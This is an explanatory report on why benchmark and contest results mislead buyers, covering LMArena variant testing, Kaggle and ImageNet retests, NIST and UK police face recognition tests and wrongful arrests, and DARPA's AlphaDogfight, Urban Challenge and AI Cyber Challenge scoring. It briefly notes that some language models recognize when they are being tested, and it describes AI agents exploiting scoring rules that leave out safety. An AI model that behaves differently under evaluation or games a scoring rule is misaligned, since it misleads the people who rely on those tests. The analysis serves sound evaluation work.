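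Singh and colleagues had also tried the practice on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. With margins of about 21 points either way, chance alone would put two identical models 12 points apart on average. But a vendor that can withdraw the lower score benefits from these chance differences.

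Arena has the better argument about luck, because a published score moves toward the model's true score as people keep voting. But new votes do not correct for tuning to voters' taste. If a vendor tries 27 variants and releases the one that arena visitors like best, later visitors will probably like it too, and its high score will last. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps vendors find their best models. That is reasonable for a buyer whose users want what arena visitors want, but a hospital choosing an AI scribe has little reason to pay for answers that win votes by being long and cheerful.

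The dispute led to some changes. In May 2025, LMArena announced in its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) that if a vendor had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the score would be provisional until the released model received 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's April 2026 policy (2026) applies a similar label to any model that a vendor tested anonymously before release. Vendors may still test several variants and receive the scores privately. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every score permanently and set a strict limit on variants, for example three at a time.

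### The Kaggle and ImageNet retests

Earlier studies found much less adaptive overfitting than is possible in the mathematical worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout, and a private part, which decides the winner. Tuning to the public part should therefore produce a gap between the two scores.

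Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at 34 contests scored by accuracy, and in all but one the private scores closely followed the public ones. The largest of these contests had 35,247 submissions. Among the top 10% of entries, which should be the most overfitted, the two scores differed by at most about one percentage point in the four largest contests.

Among the exceptions, one contest had only 90 public test cases. Another had thousands of brain recordings, but they came from just seven people. In a third, the organizers had not divided the data in a truly random way. Purchasing contests often share these faults, since they tend to have few cases from a few sites.

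In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether a decade of tuning had made two image recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, unreliable. They built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran the old models on them. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

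To find the cause, they split the change in a model's error rate *L* into three parts. With *S* for the old test set, *S′* for the new one, and *D* and *D′* for the wider populations of images behind them,

$$L_S-L_{S'}=\underbrace{(L_S-L_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}}+\underbrace{(L_D-L_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}}+\underbrace{(L_{D'}-L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

Random sampling could shift accuracy by only about one percentage point either way on a new test set of 10,000 images. The rest of the drop had to come from tuning to the old images or from a difference between the old and new images. If tuning were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, since developers had by then been tuning to the same test set for years. Instead, they generally lost less than older models. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and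 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that the new images were slightly harder. The models' ranking barely changed, although the ImageNet leader fell from first to third.

This result is a reason to trust a test's ranking of systems more than their scores. Even researchers who tried to copy a test exactly could not reproduce its scores, so a buyer is unlikely to learn a system's expected error rate from a vendor contest.

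*Patterns, predictions, and actions* suggests two reasons why repeated testing did so little harm. Many models make similar predictions, so there are fewer distinct possible entries than the worst case assumes. Researchers also tend to publish a new model only if it clearly beats the previous best, so they ignore most of the small differences produced by luck. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) offers a similar explanation.

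Both reasons are weaker in a bake-off. A vendor competing for a contract will gladly take a half-point gain. Kaggle contestants know that the private score decides the prize, so overfitting to the public score can only hurt them. But if the buyer awards the contract on the same score that vendors have been tuning to, overfitting helps vendors win.

Later evidence is more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for a model's best settings, which can choose settings that look better only on the data used to compare them. About 40% of the searches showed this effect, and neural networks were more prone to it than most of the other methods. The arena dispute also involved practices that the Kaggle and ImageNet studies did not examine, such as withholding poor scores. Some language models can also recognize when they are being tested, which neither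 study could have detected.

### Secrecy, limits and fresh tests

Keeping test data secret is the most familiar defense, and NIST applies it strictly in its face recognition tests. According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST holds most of the photographs itself, and vendors cannot train or test on them. The exception is a set of news and amateur photographs from the internet. Vendors may have encountered these, but they do not know which ones NIST chose. NIST runs the vendors' compiled software without training or altering it, and the software stays fixed throughout the test.

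NIST does give vendors feedback. Its 2018 test had three phases, starting in February, June and November, and developers received technical feedback between them. In fall 2019 NIST moved to continuous testing of new submissions. To enter the identification test, in which software searches a database for a matching face, a vendor must first show high accuracy at comparing two photographs.

These rules prevent a vendor from memorizing NIST's secret photographs, but over successive submissions it can still adapt to the kind of photographs NIST uses, mainly police mugshots. The rules also do not ensure that the software NIST tested is the software on sale. Grother and colleagues describe the entries as prototypes from the vendors' research laboratories, so a buyer has to ask whether the commercial product contains the same algorithm.

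Limiting submissions reduces what vendors can learn from feedback. By the worst-case formula, going from 100 rounds to three cuts the possible error on a test of 10,000 cases from 21.5 points to 4.0. The limit has to apply to the whole company, because people can open several accounts. In the AssetOpsBench contest, 78 of the 149 teams listed more than one username. Roelofs and colleagues question whether such limits improve reliability, since Kaggle contest results stayed reliable despite thousands of submissions. Their point is fair for large tests, but on a test with 11 questions, the margin of error is already 41 points for a single entry with no feedback, so limiting submissions can't make it reliable.

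An organizer can instead reveal less with each score. *The Ladder* proposes a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it is significantly better than the contestant's previous best, and otherwise repeats the old one. If the leaderboard also requires each improvement to be at least 2 points, a vendor's displayed score can rise at most 50 times, however many entries it submits. Random entries seldom differ by enough to change the display, and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* reports that a variant of this method withstands the boosting attack. But honest developers also learn less about what their product gets wrong.

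Fresh test cases are a stronger defense if the award depends on them. A buyer can let vendors practice on one set of cases, freeze their entries, and then score each entry once on a new set that nobody has submitted against. The new set may differ in difficulty from the old one, as the rebuilt ImageNet did, so the buyer should compare vendors on their new scores and ignore any drop from their practice scores.

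A fresh test does not protect a buyer against a specially built entry, which may do just as well on the new cases but not be the product the buyer receives. Arena now requires vendors that release a model early on its site to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release publicly. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. A buyer can check for this similarly by rerunning part of the contest on the delivered product.

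## When test conditions and settings differ from use: NIST's face recognition tests

A buyer may get different results from the same software that won a contest, because the inputs are worse in use than in the test or the buyer chooses a different setting. Records of this problem are unusually good for face recognition. NIST has tested vendors' algorithms on the same photographs for years, and Britain's national measurement laboratory has tested the software that police there use every day.

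### Matching and the operating point

A face recognition algorithm converts each photograph to a set of numbers and compares two sets to produce a similarity score. One-to-one matching compares a face with a single stored photograph, as when a passport gate checks a traveler against a passport. One-to-many matching compares a photograph of an unknown person, called the probe, with every photograph in a database and returns the most similar ones as candidates. Police use it to identify people in security camera images.

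In a one-to-many search, the false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the database that still return a candidate. Police cannot work out from these rates alone how many of their candidates are the wrong person, because that also depends on how often the person they want is in the database.

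A search can be set to return only candidates whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false candidates but also some true ones, so an algorithm's false positive and false negative rates both depend on the threshold. The threshold a buyer chooses is called the operating point. With no threshold, a search always returns someone, so every search for a person who isn't in the database produces a false positive.

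The size of the database matters too. If each photograph of a stranger has a chance *f* of scoring above the threshold, and the comparisons are independent, a search of *N* photographs has a false positive rate of

$$\text{FPIR}=1-(1-f)^N\approx Nf$$

While the rate is small, a database ten times as large produces about ten times as many false alarms at the same threshold.

### What NIST measures

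NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, called the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023, covers both one-to-one and one-to-many matching. NIST runs the vendors' prototypes as black boxes. In the 2019 report by Grother and colleagues, the main one-to-many test used 26.6 million police photographs of 12.3 million people. Smaller sets contained webcam pictures, side views, and news and amateur photographs. NIST publishes results under each developer's name, including miss rates at different thresholds and database sizes, search speed, and differences between demographic groups.

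The best algorithms make very few errors on good photographs. In 2019 they failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches of a database of 12 million people, and most of those errors involved aging, facial injuries or poor pictures. In 2025 the Japanese company NEC announced that it had come first with an error rate of 0.07% on a database of that size.

False alarms are much less evenly spread. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites research finding that the system that performed best as of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The ratio is that large partly because false positives are so rare among the men, the group the system handles best, so it does not show that they are common among the women.

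NIST does not certify products or set a pass mark, and it cannot know which threshold a buyer will choose, which photographs the buyer will search with or who will check the candidate matches. A police force can use the results to exclude weak algorithms, but it has to test the rest of its system separately. London's Metropolitan Police say they did roughly this. They and South Wales Police knew from NIST's tests that their algorithm performed well, then had a British laboratory test it to learn how it would perform in operation.

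### The test of the UK police database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million police custody photographs. Forces across the UK run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the database's software. The software comes from the German company Cognitec, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test.

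The laboratory used photographs of 401 people, mostly actors and film extras, with some teenage police cadets. Some were in the style of police mugshots. Others were selfies or pictures taken with smartphones and ordinary cameras, indoors and out. The photographers retook blurred smartphone pictures. The laboratory searched for these people among about 180,000 custody photographs from London, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

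The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, at several thresholds. The table converts the laboratory's rates into true matches per 1,000 searches for people in the database and false alarms per 1,000 searches for people outside it.

| Threshold | True matches found | False alarms, all probes | White probes | Asian probes | Black probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
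| 0.90 | 919 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 | 0.4 | 40 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 | 24 | 186 | 237 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 | 116 | 437 | 510 |

The widely reported false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people apply only at a threshold of 0.8 and with this database. At that setting, 1,000 searches for Black women who were not in the database would produce 99 false alarms, compared with four for Black men and one for white women.

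The Black rate is about 140 times the white rate, but that ratio is much less certain than the existence of a gap. The white rate has a standard error as large as the rate itself, as it would if it were based on a single false alarm. The Black rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, about twice what independent searches would give, because the laboratory searched for the same 111 Black people repeatedly. Those roughly 1,080 searches provide about as much information as 230 independent ones.

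A buyer who looked only at how often the software found the right person would have missed the differences in false alarms between groups. At a threshold of 0.8, the software found 99.2% of the Black people who were in the database, 99.4% of the Asian people and 98.7% of the white people, who had the fewest false alarms.

The National Physical Laboratory explains that a false match in this type of search harms someone in the database, not the person in the probe photograph. The person harmed resembles the unknown suspect and may become a suspect as a result. Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe, so the higher false alarm rate for Black probes mainly affects Black people whom police have photographed before.

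### How police searches differ from the test

The laboratory said it aimed to assess the software in an operational setting, but it classified the work as a technology evaluation. The test photographs had about 200 pixels between the eyes, while police often search with stills from security, doorbell and dashboard cameras. Poor photographs change the scores of both true and false matches, so the laboratory notes that police may need to adjust the match threshold for the type of image.

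The stored photographs can also be poor. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a Scottish review judged a sizeable portion of custody images from 2019 to 2024 unusable for face searches. Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches on the national database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. The 2% match rate is not directly comparable with the laboratory's hit rate of over 99%, since many of the suspects were probably not in the database. The number of successful searches does not show how many of the others failed for that reason and how many failed because of a bad photograph.

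The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test database. By the formula above, an overall false positive rate of 2.7% on 180,000 photographs would become an average of almost three false candidates per search on 19 million. This estimate is rough because comparisons are not independent, since some faces resemble many others, and because the national database does not contain equal numbers from each group.

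The test's mix of suspects makes its false positive rate higher than it would be in police use. At a threshold of 0.7, the laboratory measured a rate of about 34% when the probes were evenly divided among six groups of men and women. The rate fell to 13% when it reweighted the probes to resemble the people police arrest, who are mostly white men. The gap between groups remained, with Asian men accounting for about 7% of the arrests in that calculation but 27% of the false top candidates.

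The software also differed. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's product, which dates from 2020, although the current version was 5.9. Cognitec told the outlet that later versions were more accurate and much less biased, and that it had completely replaced the part of the software that finds the face in a picture.

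NIST's figures support the claim of improvement. The false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% with a 2018 version to 0.5% with one that Cognitec submitted in 2024. But neither police version is the one in NIST's latest results. Cognitec develops several series of algorithms that differ in speed and memory use, and it says the 2024 entry's accuracy is between that of versions 5.5 and 5.9. A police buyer who looked up Cognitec's newest score would therefore have found a result for a more accurate algorithm than the one officers were using.

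The Home Office had warning of problems with version 5.5 long before the laboratory's report. The 2021 upgrade was a large improvement by the usual measure of success. Home Office tests after the upgrade found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups, as Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

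### The stricter threshold and its reversal

Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, who obtained internal documents, report that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

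On the laboratory's photographs, using a stricter threshold of 0.85 instead of 0.80 loses only 16 true matches in 1,000 searches and removes 25 of 27 false alarms. The police experience could be interpreted in two ways.

If the software finds people in police photographs as reliably as in the laboratory's, most of the leads that police lost were false. At 0.90, the strictest setting in the table, it would still find about 92% of the people who are in the database. If the new police setting was no stricter than that, a return rate of 14% implies that at most about 15% of the searches were for someone in the database. At the old setting, 56% of searches returned something, and almost three-quarters of those would then have returned only the wrong people.

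If poor photographs lower the scores of true matches, the stricter setting may have lost many real suspects, as the forces believed. A count of possible matches can't show whether it did, so the police would need to check how many of the lost leads investigators had confirmed by other evidence. Pete Fussey, a professor who formerly reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raises the question of whether face recognition is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. That question is hard to answer while nobody publishes the number of confirmed matches at each setting.

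The Home Office and the council would not disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office said the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. The laboratory measured a rate of 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85, so the police setting at that time was probably about 0.8 or lower, if it included a threshold at all. In that case, the absolute gap in false alarm rates between groups would be at least as large as in the widely reported figures. At 0.75, for example, the false alarm rate was 2.4% for white probes and 23.7% for Black probes. The Home Office said the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with these results unless those circumstances include ordinary use.

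Outside regulators could not comment on the choice of threshold because they did not know about the bias. The deputy head of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing the office had only just heard of the bias, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

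### The replacement from Idemia

The Home Office chose a replacement from the French company Idemia through what was effectively a bake-off. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test describes an open competition that judged bidders partly on how well their algorithms performed in the department's own test environment. The laboratory separately tested the chosen algorithm on the same 401 people, so the result is less likely to be inflated by the luck that can help a bidder win.

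The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that Idemia's software found every person who was in the database and raised no false alarms at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981. These thresholds are on Idemia's own scale, so buyers cannot compare them with Cognitec's 0.8 or use one product's setting in another. NEC's software, for example, has a default threshold of 0.6, according to ID Tech, an industry news site.

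Comparing the products at similar overall error rates is more informative. At a loose setting that produced false alarms in 5% of searches, the laboratory found significant differences in Idemia's false alarms only between age groups. Cognitec, however, had a large racial gap at an overall false alarm rate of 2.7%. A well-chosen threshold therefore doesn't fully explain Idemia's advantage.

The range of thresholds over which Idemia's algorithm performed perfectly still depends on the test conditions. At a much stricter threshold of 7,727, it found 95.2% of white people, 92.5% of Black people and 90.2% of Black women. Poor photographs could cause similar misses even at a moderate threshold, because they can lower the scores of true matches.

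A perfect score is also limited evidence when the test is small. The laboratory tested 60 Black women, and by the rule of three, no false alarms among 60 people is compatible with up to about 5% of Black women causing one. That limit applies to a search of 180,000 photographs, while a search of the real database has about 100 times as many chances of a false match. The winner made no errors across a range of settings, so police have some room to raise the threshold to compensate. But a test in which the winner makes no mistakes can't show how far they need to raise it, or whether a rival would have done better with harder photographs.

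The Home Office said it would base its recommended settings partly on the laboratory's results and would monitor accuracy and fairness in use. It planned an operational test of the algorithm for early 2026. That test would be most useful if it recorded which candidates later proved correct, because the laboratory's tests can't provide that information.

### Wrongful arrests

A false candidate leads to a wrongful arrest only if people accept it as a match. The Home Office requires a trained operator to compare the faces, an investigating officer to review the match, and police to seek other evidence before they act. The National Physical Laboratory excluded these checks from its test, so its false alarm rates are for results that no human had reviewed.

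Human reviewers should catch many of these errors, but they see the faces they are most likely to mistake for the person being sought. A search picks the closest lookalikes from 19 million photographs, and a larger database will usually contain closer ones. Reviewers who do well with randomly chosen pairs of faces may do worse with these lookalikes.

Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, while he was working at home in Southampton, for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* dates the arrest to January 8, 2026. Police had searched the national database using footage of the burglar, and the software had returned Choudhury's photograph. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Choudhury had a beard and thought the burglar looked about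 ten years younger. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day, but police held him for almost ten hours.

Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". A spokesperson later said that it rested on the officers' own visual assessment. Both can be true, because the software wrongly returned Choudhury as a candidate and the officers then wrongly judged that he was the man in the footage. They also arrested him before checking where he had been. Police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out.

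As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. The Choudhury arrest came two months later. In January 2026, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom they had wrongly arrested after a face recognition match and held for 13 hours. His case does not necessarily contradict the official figure, because the force also uses its own NEC software, which may have produced the match. But the official figure includes only cases that forces reported, and a force may not recognize or record an arrest as the result of a bad match.

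By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the US after face recognition matches. The Post found that police could probably have cleared most of those people before arresting them by taking basic steps such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos. Its total is a minimum based on cases that became public, and it covers a different country with different systems. Neither country's count gives an error rate without the number of searches and the outcome of each.

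The UK government asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Minister Sarah Jones told Parliament in March 2026 that the inspectors would look at whether wrongful arrests had occurred or were likely (Parallel Parliament, *Police*, 2026). The inspectorate published its findings in November. According to a summary by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. In some cases officers relied on a match without enough other checks. They did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why.

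These findings weaken the Home Office's main reassurance, that trained people catch the software's mistakes. They do not show how often the checks fail, and poor records would make that hard to measure. The government now plans a law that would create an independent body to monitor police use of face recognition and enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

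### The dispute over NIST's scores

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute argued in Tech Policy Press in August 2025 that high benchmark scores give a misleading picture of police face recognition. They said the tests do not reflect the poor images, large databases and varied populations of real use. The UK records support the point about images, and the UK tests that produced near-perfect scores used a far smaller database than the police do. The objection about database size is weaker against NIST, which has tested searches among 12 million people. NIST also reports errors by demographic group.

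The Security Industry Association, a trade group, defends face recognition by pointing out that each of the 150 best algorithms in one round of NIST tests was over 99% accurate for Black men, white men, Black women and white women. That is good evidence against the claim that face recognition doesn't work for some of these groups. But this accuracy measures how often an algorithm recognizes the right person. Cognitec's version 5.5 also found about 99% of people in each racial group at a threshold of 0.8, yet its false alarm rates differed enormously between groups.

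The case for NIST's tests is stronger as a comparison of algorithms than as a forecast. NIST's 2019 report on demographic effects found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, but that some of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms, including Idemia's, had no detectable differences. Six years later, the British laboratory found no racial gap in Idemia's false alarms in a test using different photographs. It had earlier found no demographic variation in NEC's searches of stored images, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*.

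These results suggest that some differences between vendors persist across different sets of test photographs and several years of software updates. Two successful vendors are too few to establish a correlation, and both tests ran algorithms on stored images. NIST's result was still useful for identifying in advance which products could avoid the bias that British police later found in Cognitec's product.

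The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, holds that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use even if it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). More accurate tests can't resolve that objection, because it concerns the power that a working system gives to police.

### Homeland Security's biometric rallies

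The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs tests that are closer to real use than NIST's tests on stored photographs. Since 2018, it has held biometric technology rallies at a test site in Maryland, where it tests how well vendors' systems photograph and identify volunteers walking through a staged checkpoint. In these scenario evaluations, a system can fail because it did not take a usable picture.

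The 2020 rally tested combinations of cameras and algorithms on 582 volunteers, with and without face masks. Without masks, the median combination identified about 93% of volunteers and the best identified about 100%. With masks, the median fell to 77% and the best to 96%. The gap between the best and the median grew from about seven points to 19, so a buyer who saw only the results without masks would have underestimated how much the choice of vendor mattered when people wore them.

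Cameras caused nearly all the errors in the department's 2022 trial with small groups. This limits what a buyer can infer from an algorithm's rank in NIST's tests, since a better algorithm can't identify someone the camera missed. Some failures may be easy to fix at a checkpoint, where an operator can move a camera or ask a traveler to stop, but police who search with old security footage usually can't take another picture.

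DHS publishes its rally results under aliases, so the public mostly learns a vendor's name when the vendor chooses to reveal it, and vendors with poor results have little reason to do so. According to ID Tech, the US company Paravision achieved a 100% true identification rate across Asian, Black and white volunteers, and across men and women, in one of the department's tests. That rate measures how often a system correctly identifies people, so it can't rule out the kind of false alarms that the British laboratory found. An algorithm would seldom produce false alarms at a checkpoint that compares each traveler with a short passenger list, but the same algorithm might often produce them when searching a police database of 19 million photographs.

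## When the scoring rules leave safety out: DARPA challenges

A contest's ranking can't reflect a hazard that its scoring rule leaves out, however realistic the test is. This can also make the entries more dangerous, because developers train their systems to score points and have no reason to give any up for safety. AlphaDogfight, DARPA's 2020 simulated air combat contest, left out the separation rules that fighter pilots follow in training. The 2007 Urban Challenge required vehicles to obey traffic law, but its course had no pedestrians. The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, penalized wrong software repairs, but only lightly.

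### AlphaDogfight

AI agents from eight companies flew simulated F-16s against one another, one on one and with guns only, and the winner then fought an experienced F-16 pilot. The agents did not have to pull a trigger. An agent did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone extending from its nose. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe Lockheed Martin's entry and give the damage per second at a distance of *d* feet as

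$$D=\frac{3000-d}{2500}\quad\text{for } 500\le d\le 3000$$

and zero at any other distance. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

The contest's damage formula rewarded getting close. An agent did damage at a rate of 0.4 from 2,000 feet and at the maximum rate of 1 from 500 feet, which is the closest that pilots may fly to each other in training. Pilots in training also may not shoot from more than 135 degrees, where 180 degrees is head-on. Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the contest, reports that the simulation included neither limit. An agent could do no damage from closer than 500 feet, but it faced no penalty for risking a collision. Two aircraft closing at a combined 1,200 miles per hour cover 500 feet in about 0.3 seconds.

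Heron Systems, a small company, won with an agent that turned hard from the start of each fight to take high-angle shots. The agent scored 213 kills against other AI agents and lost 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity. It then beat the human pilot 5–0. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the program for DARPA, told Aviation Week that both aircraft in that match "were violating routinely" the training limits.

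The missing rules may have affected which company won. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, said that in many of Heron's fights with Lockheed's second-place agent, both aircraft were pointing at each other and doing damage. Heron won because its agent held its aim more steadily. The 135-degree limit would have ruled out those shots. Heron might still have won with other tactics, but the contest provides no evidence on that.

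The teams did fix the one flying hazard that would lose them a match. In earlier trials, Heron's agents had dropped below the minimum altitude in almost half of defensive situations, so the company made fixing this its priority for the final. When the human pilot took the last fight down to the minimum altitude, Heron's agent stayed above it. Lockheed's agent used a top-level program to switch between three flying styles, and Pope and colleagues trained that program with a penalty for flying too low but none for flying too close to the opponent. One style did have a penalty for getting too close, but only to keep the agent from overshooting an opponent it was chasing. The other two learned to attack from any direction, including head-on. Both teams would probably have taught their agents to keep their distance if DARPA had set a 500-foot minimum distance as it set a minimum altitude.

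A defender of the scoring can reply that these limits would not apply in real combat. The pilot, whom DARPA identified only by the call sign Banger, said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take such a shot at an enemy, which is a good reason to measure the skill. But he also said that training habits make pilots reluctant to fly into positions that risk a collision, and that the AI would exploit this. The AI therefore won 5–0 partly because it more readily took risks that were harmless in a simulator. It also had perfect information about both aircraft, while Banger wore a virtual-reality headset.

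Small technical changes could also alter the results. When Pope and colleagues ran the same software on a different type of graphics processor, their agent sometimes lost a fight it would otherwise have won. The two processors' outputs differed by about one part in a million, but the agent acted 50 times a second and the differences accumulated. The team solved the problem by rounding the numbers. An agent in a real aircraft would have to cope with much larger disturbances, such as sensor errors, which the simulation did not include.

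### The X-62A flights

AlphaDogfight was a preliminary to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, which moved AI agents from simulators to real aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that in December 2022 developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to the base. Some of those changes improved performance, so the total includes more than safety work.

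FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that two pilots stayed in the cockpit for safety and that engineers updated the software overnight between flights. The team also wrote safety algorithms for the AI pilot and added fail-safes. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive maneuvers, then offensive ones, then nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet, according to the deputy head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, quoted in DefenseScoop (2024). At that distance, which is four times the minimum in training, AlphaDogfight's formula gives less than half the maximum damage.

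The X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight, according to a DARPA video that Breaking Defense (2024) cites. Even if that covers all 21 flights, the true violation rate could be as high as about 14% by the rule of three, and the software kept changing between flights. The flights are still much better evidence about safety than the simulated contest, because the test team set limits and watched whether the aircraft stayed within them. They are not evidence that Heron's agent was safer than its rivals, or that the 2020 version would have been safe to fly.

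### The Urban Challenge and two later crashes

The Urban Challenge did make safe driving part of the test. Driverless vehicles ran simulated supply missions in a mock town on a closed air base in Victorville, California. They had to cover 60 miles in under six hours while obeying traffic law, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Urban Challenge* (2006). Nuit Blanche's *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) reproduces DARPA's criteria, which covered collisions, speed limits, stop lines, following distance and right of way at intersections.

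DARPA also screened entrants before it let them into traffic. DARPA reports that it invited 35 of 89 applicants to a qualifying event and that 11 reached the final, where they drove among one another and human-driven cars. Six finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won in just over four hours, and Stanford's Junior came second. The entries from Cornell and MIT collided at low speed, partly because neither could predict the other's next move, but both finished.

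The course had no pedestrians, so a vehicle could win without being able to recognize a person or predict where one would walk. DARPA had good reason to keep people away from experimental vehicles, and testing with dummies would have made a hard contest harder. But the results provide no evidence of how safely a vehicle would drive around pedestrians, the most important hazard on a city street.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but that the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

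The board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also faulted how Uber oversaw its operators and assessed risks. The Urban Challenge could not have tested an operator's attention, since its vehicles drove entirely under computer control.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and that it was designed to leave the lane after a side impact instead of staying still. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

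The Uber and Cruise crashes happened 11 and 16 years after the contest and involved different systems, so they do not refute its ranking. Boss may well have driven better than Junior on the tasks DARPA set. The crashes show hazards that the contest never measured: people in the road, inattentive supervisors, and what a car does after it hits someone. A buyer who wanted evidence on any of these in 2007 would have needed a different test.

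### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored errors

The AI Cyber Challenge's scoring rule took more account of users than AlphaDogfight's did. The contest was for systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 tasks based on real open-source programs, in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by finalists and organizers, explains the scoring in detail.

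A team earned up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw, up to 6 for a patch that repaired it, and up to 1 for judging whether a flaw report was valid. It earned further points for correctly linking these items, but lost points if any link was wrong. A patch or triggering input submitted at the deadline was worth half as much as one submitted immediately. The organizers then multiplied the team's points on each task by

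$$AM=1-(1-r)^4$$

where *r* is the share of its submissions on that task that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing. One that was right half the time lost 6% of its points, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%.

The scoring formula appears to penalize false submissions only slightly when a team is usually right, although the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), describes them as significantly degrading the overall score. Suppose a team has 30 points on a task from nine accurate submissions and one wrong one. A patch for another suspected flaw would lower its score by about 0.03 points if wrong and raise it by between 3 and 6 points if right. By this rule alone, submitting a patch with only a 2% chance of being right would raise the team's expected score. The penalty could be larger if the team had linked the patch to other findings.

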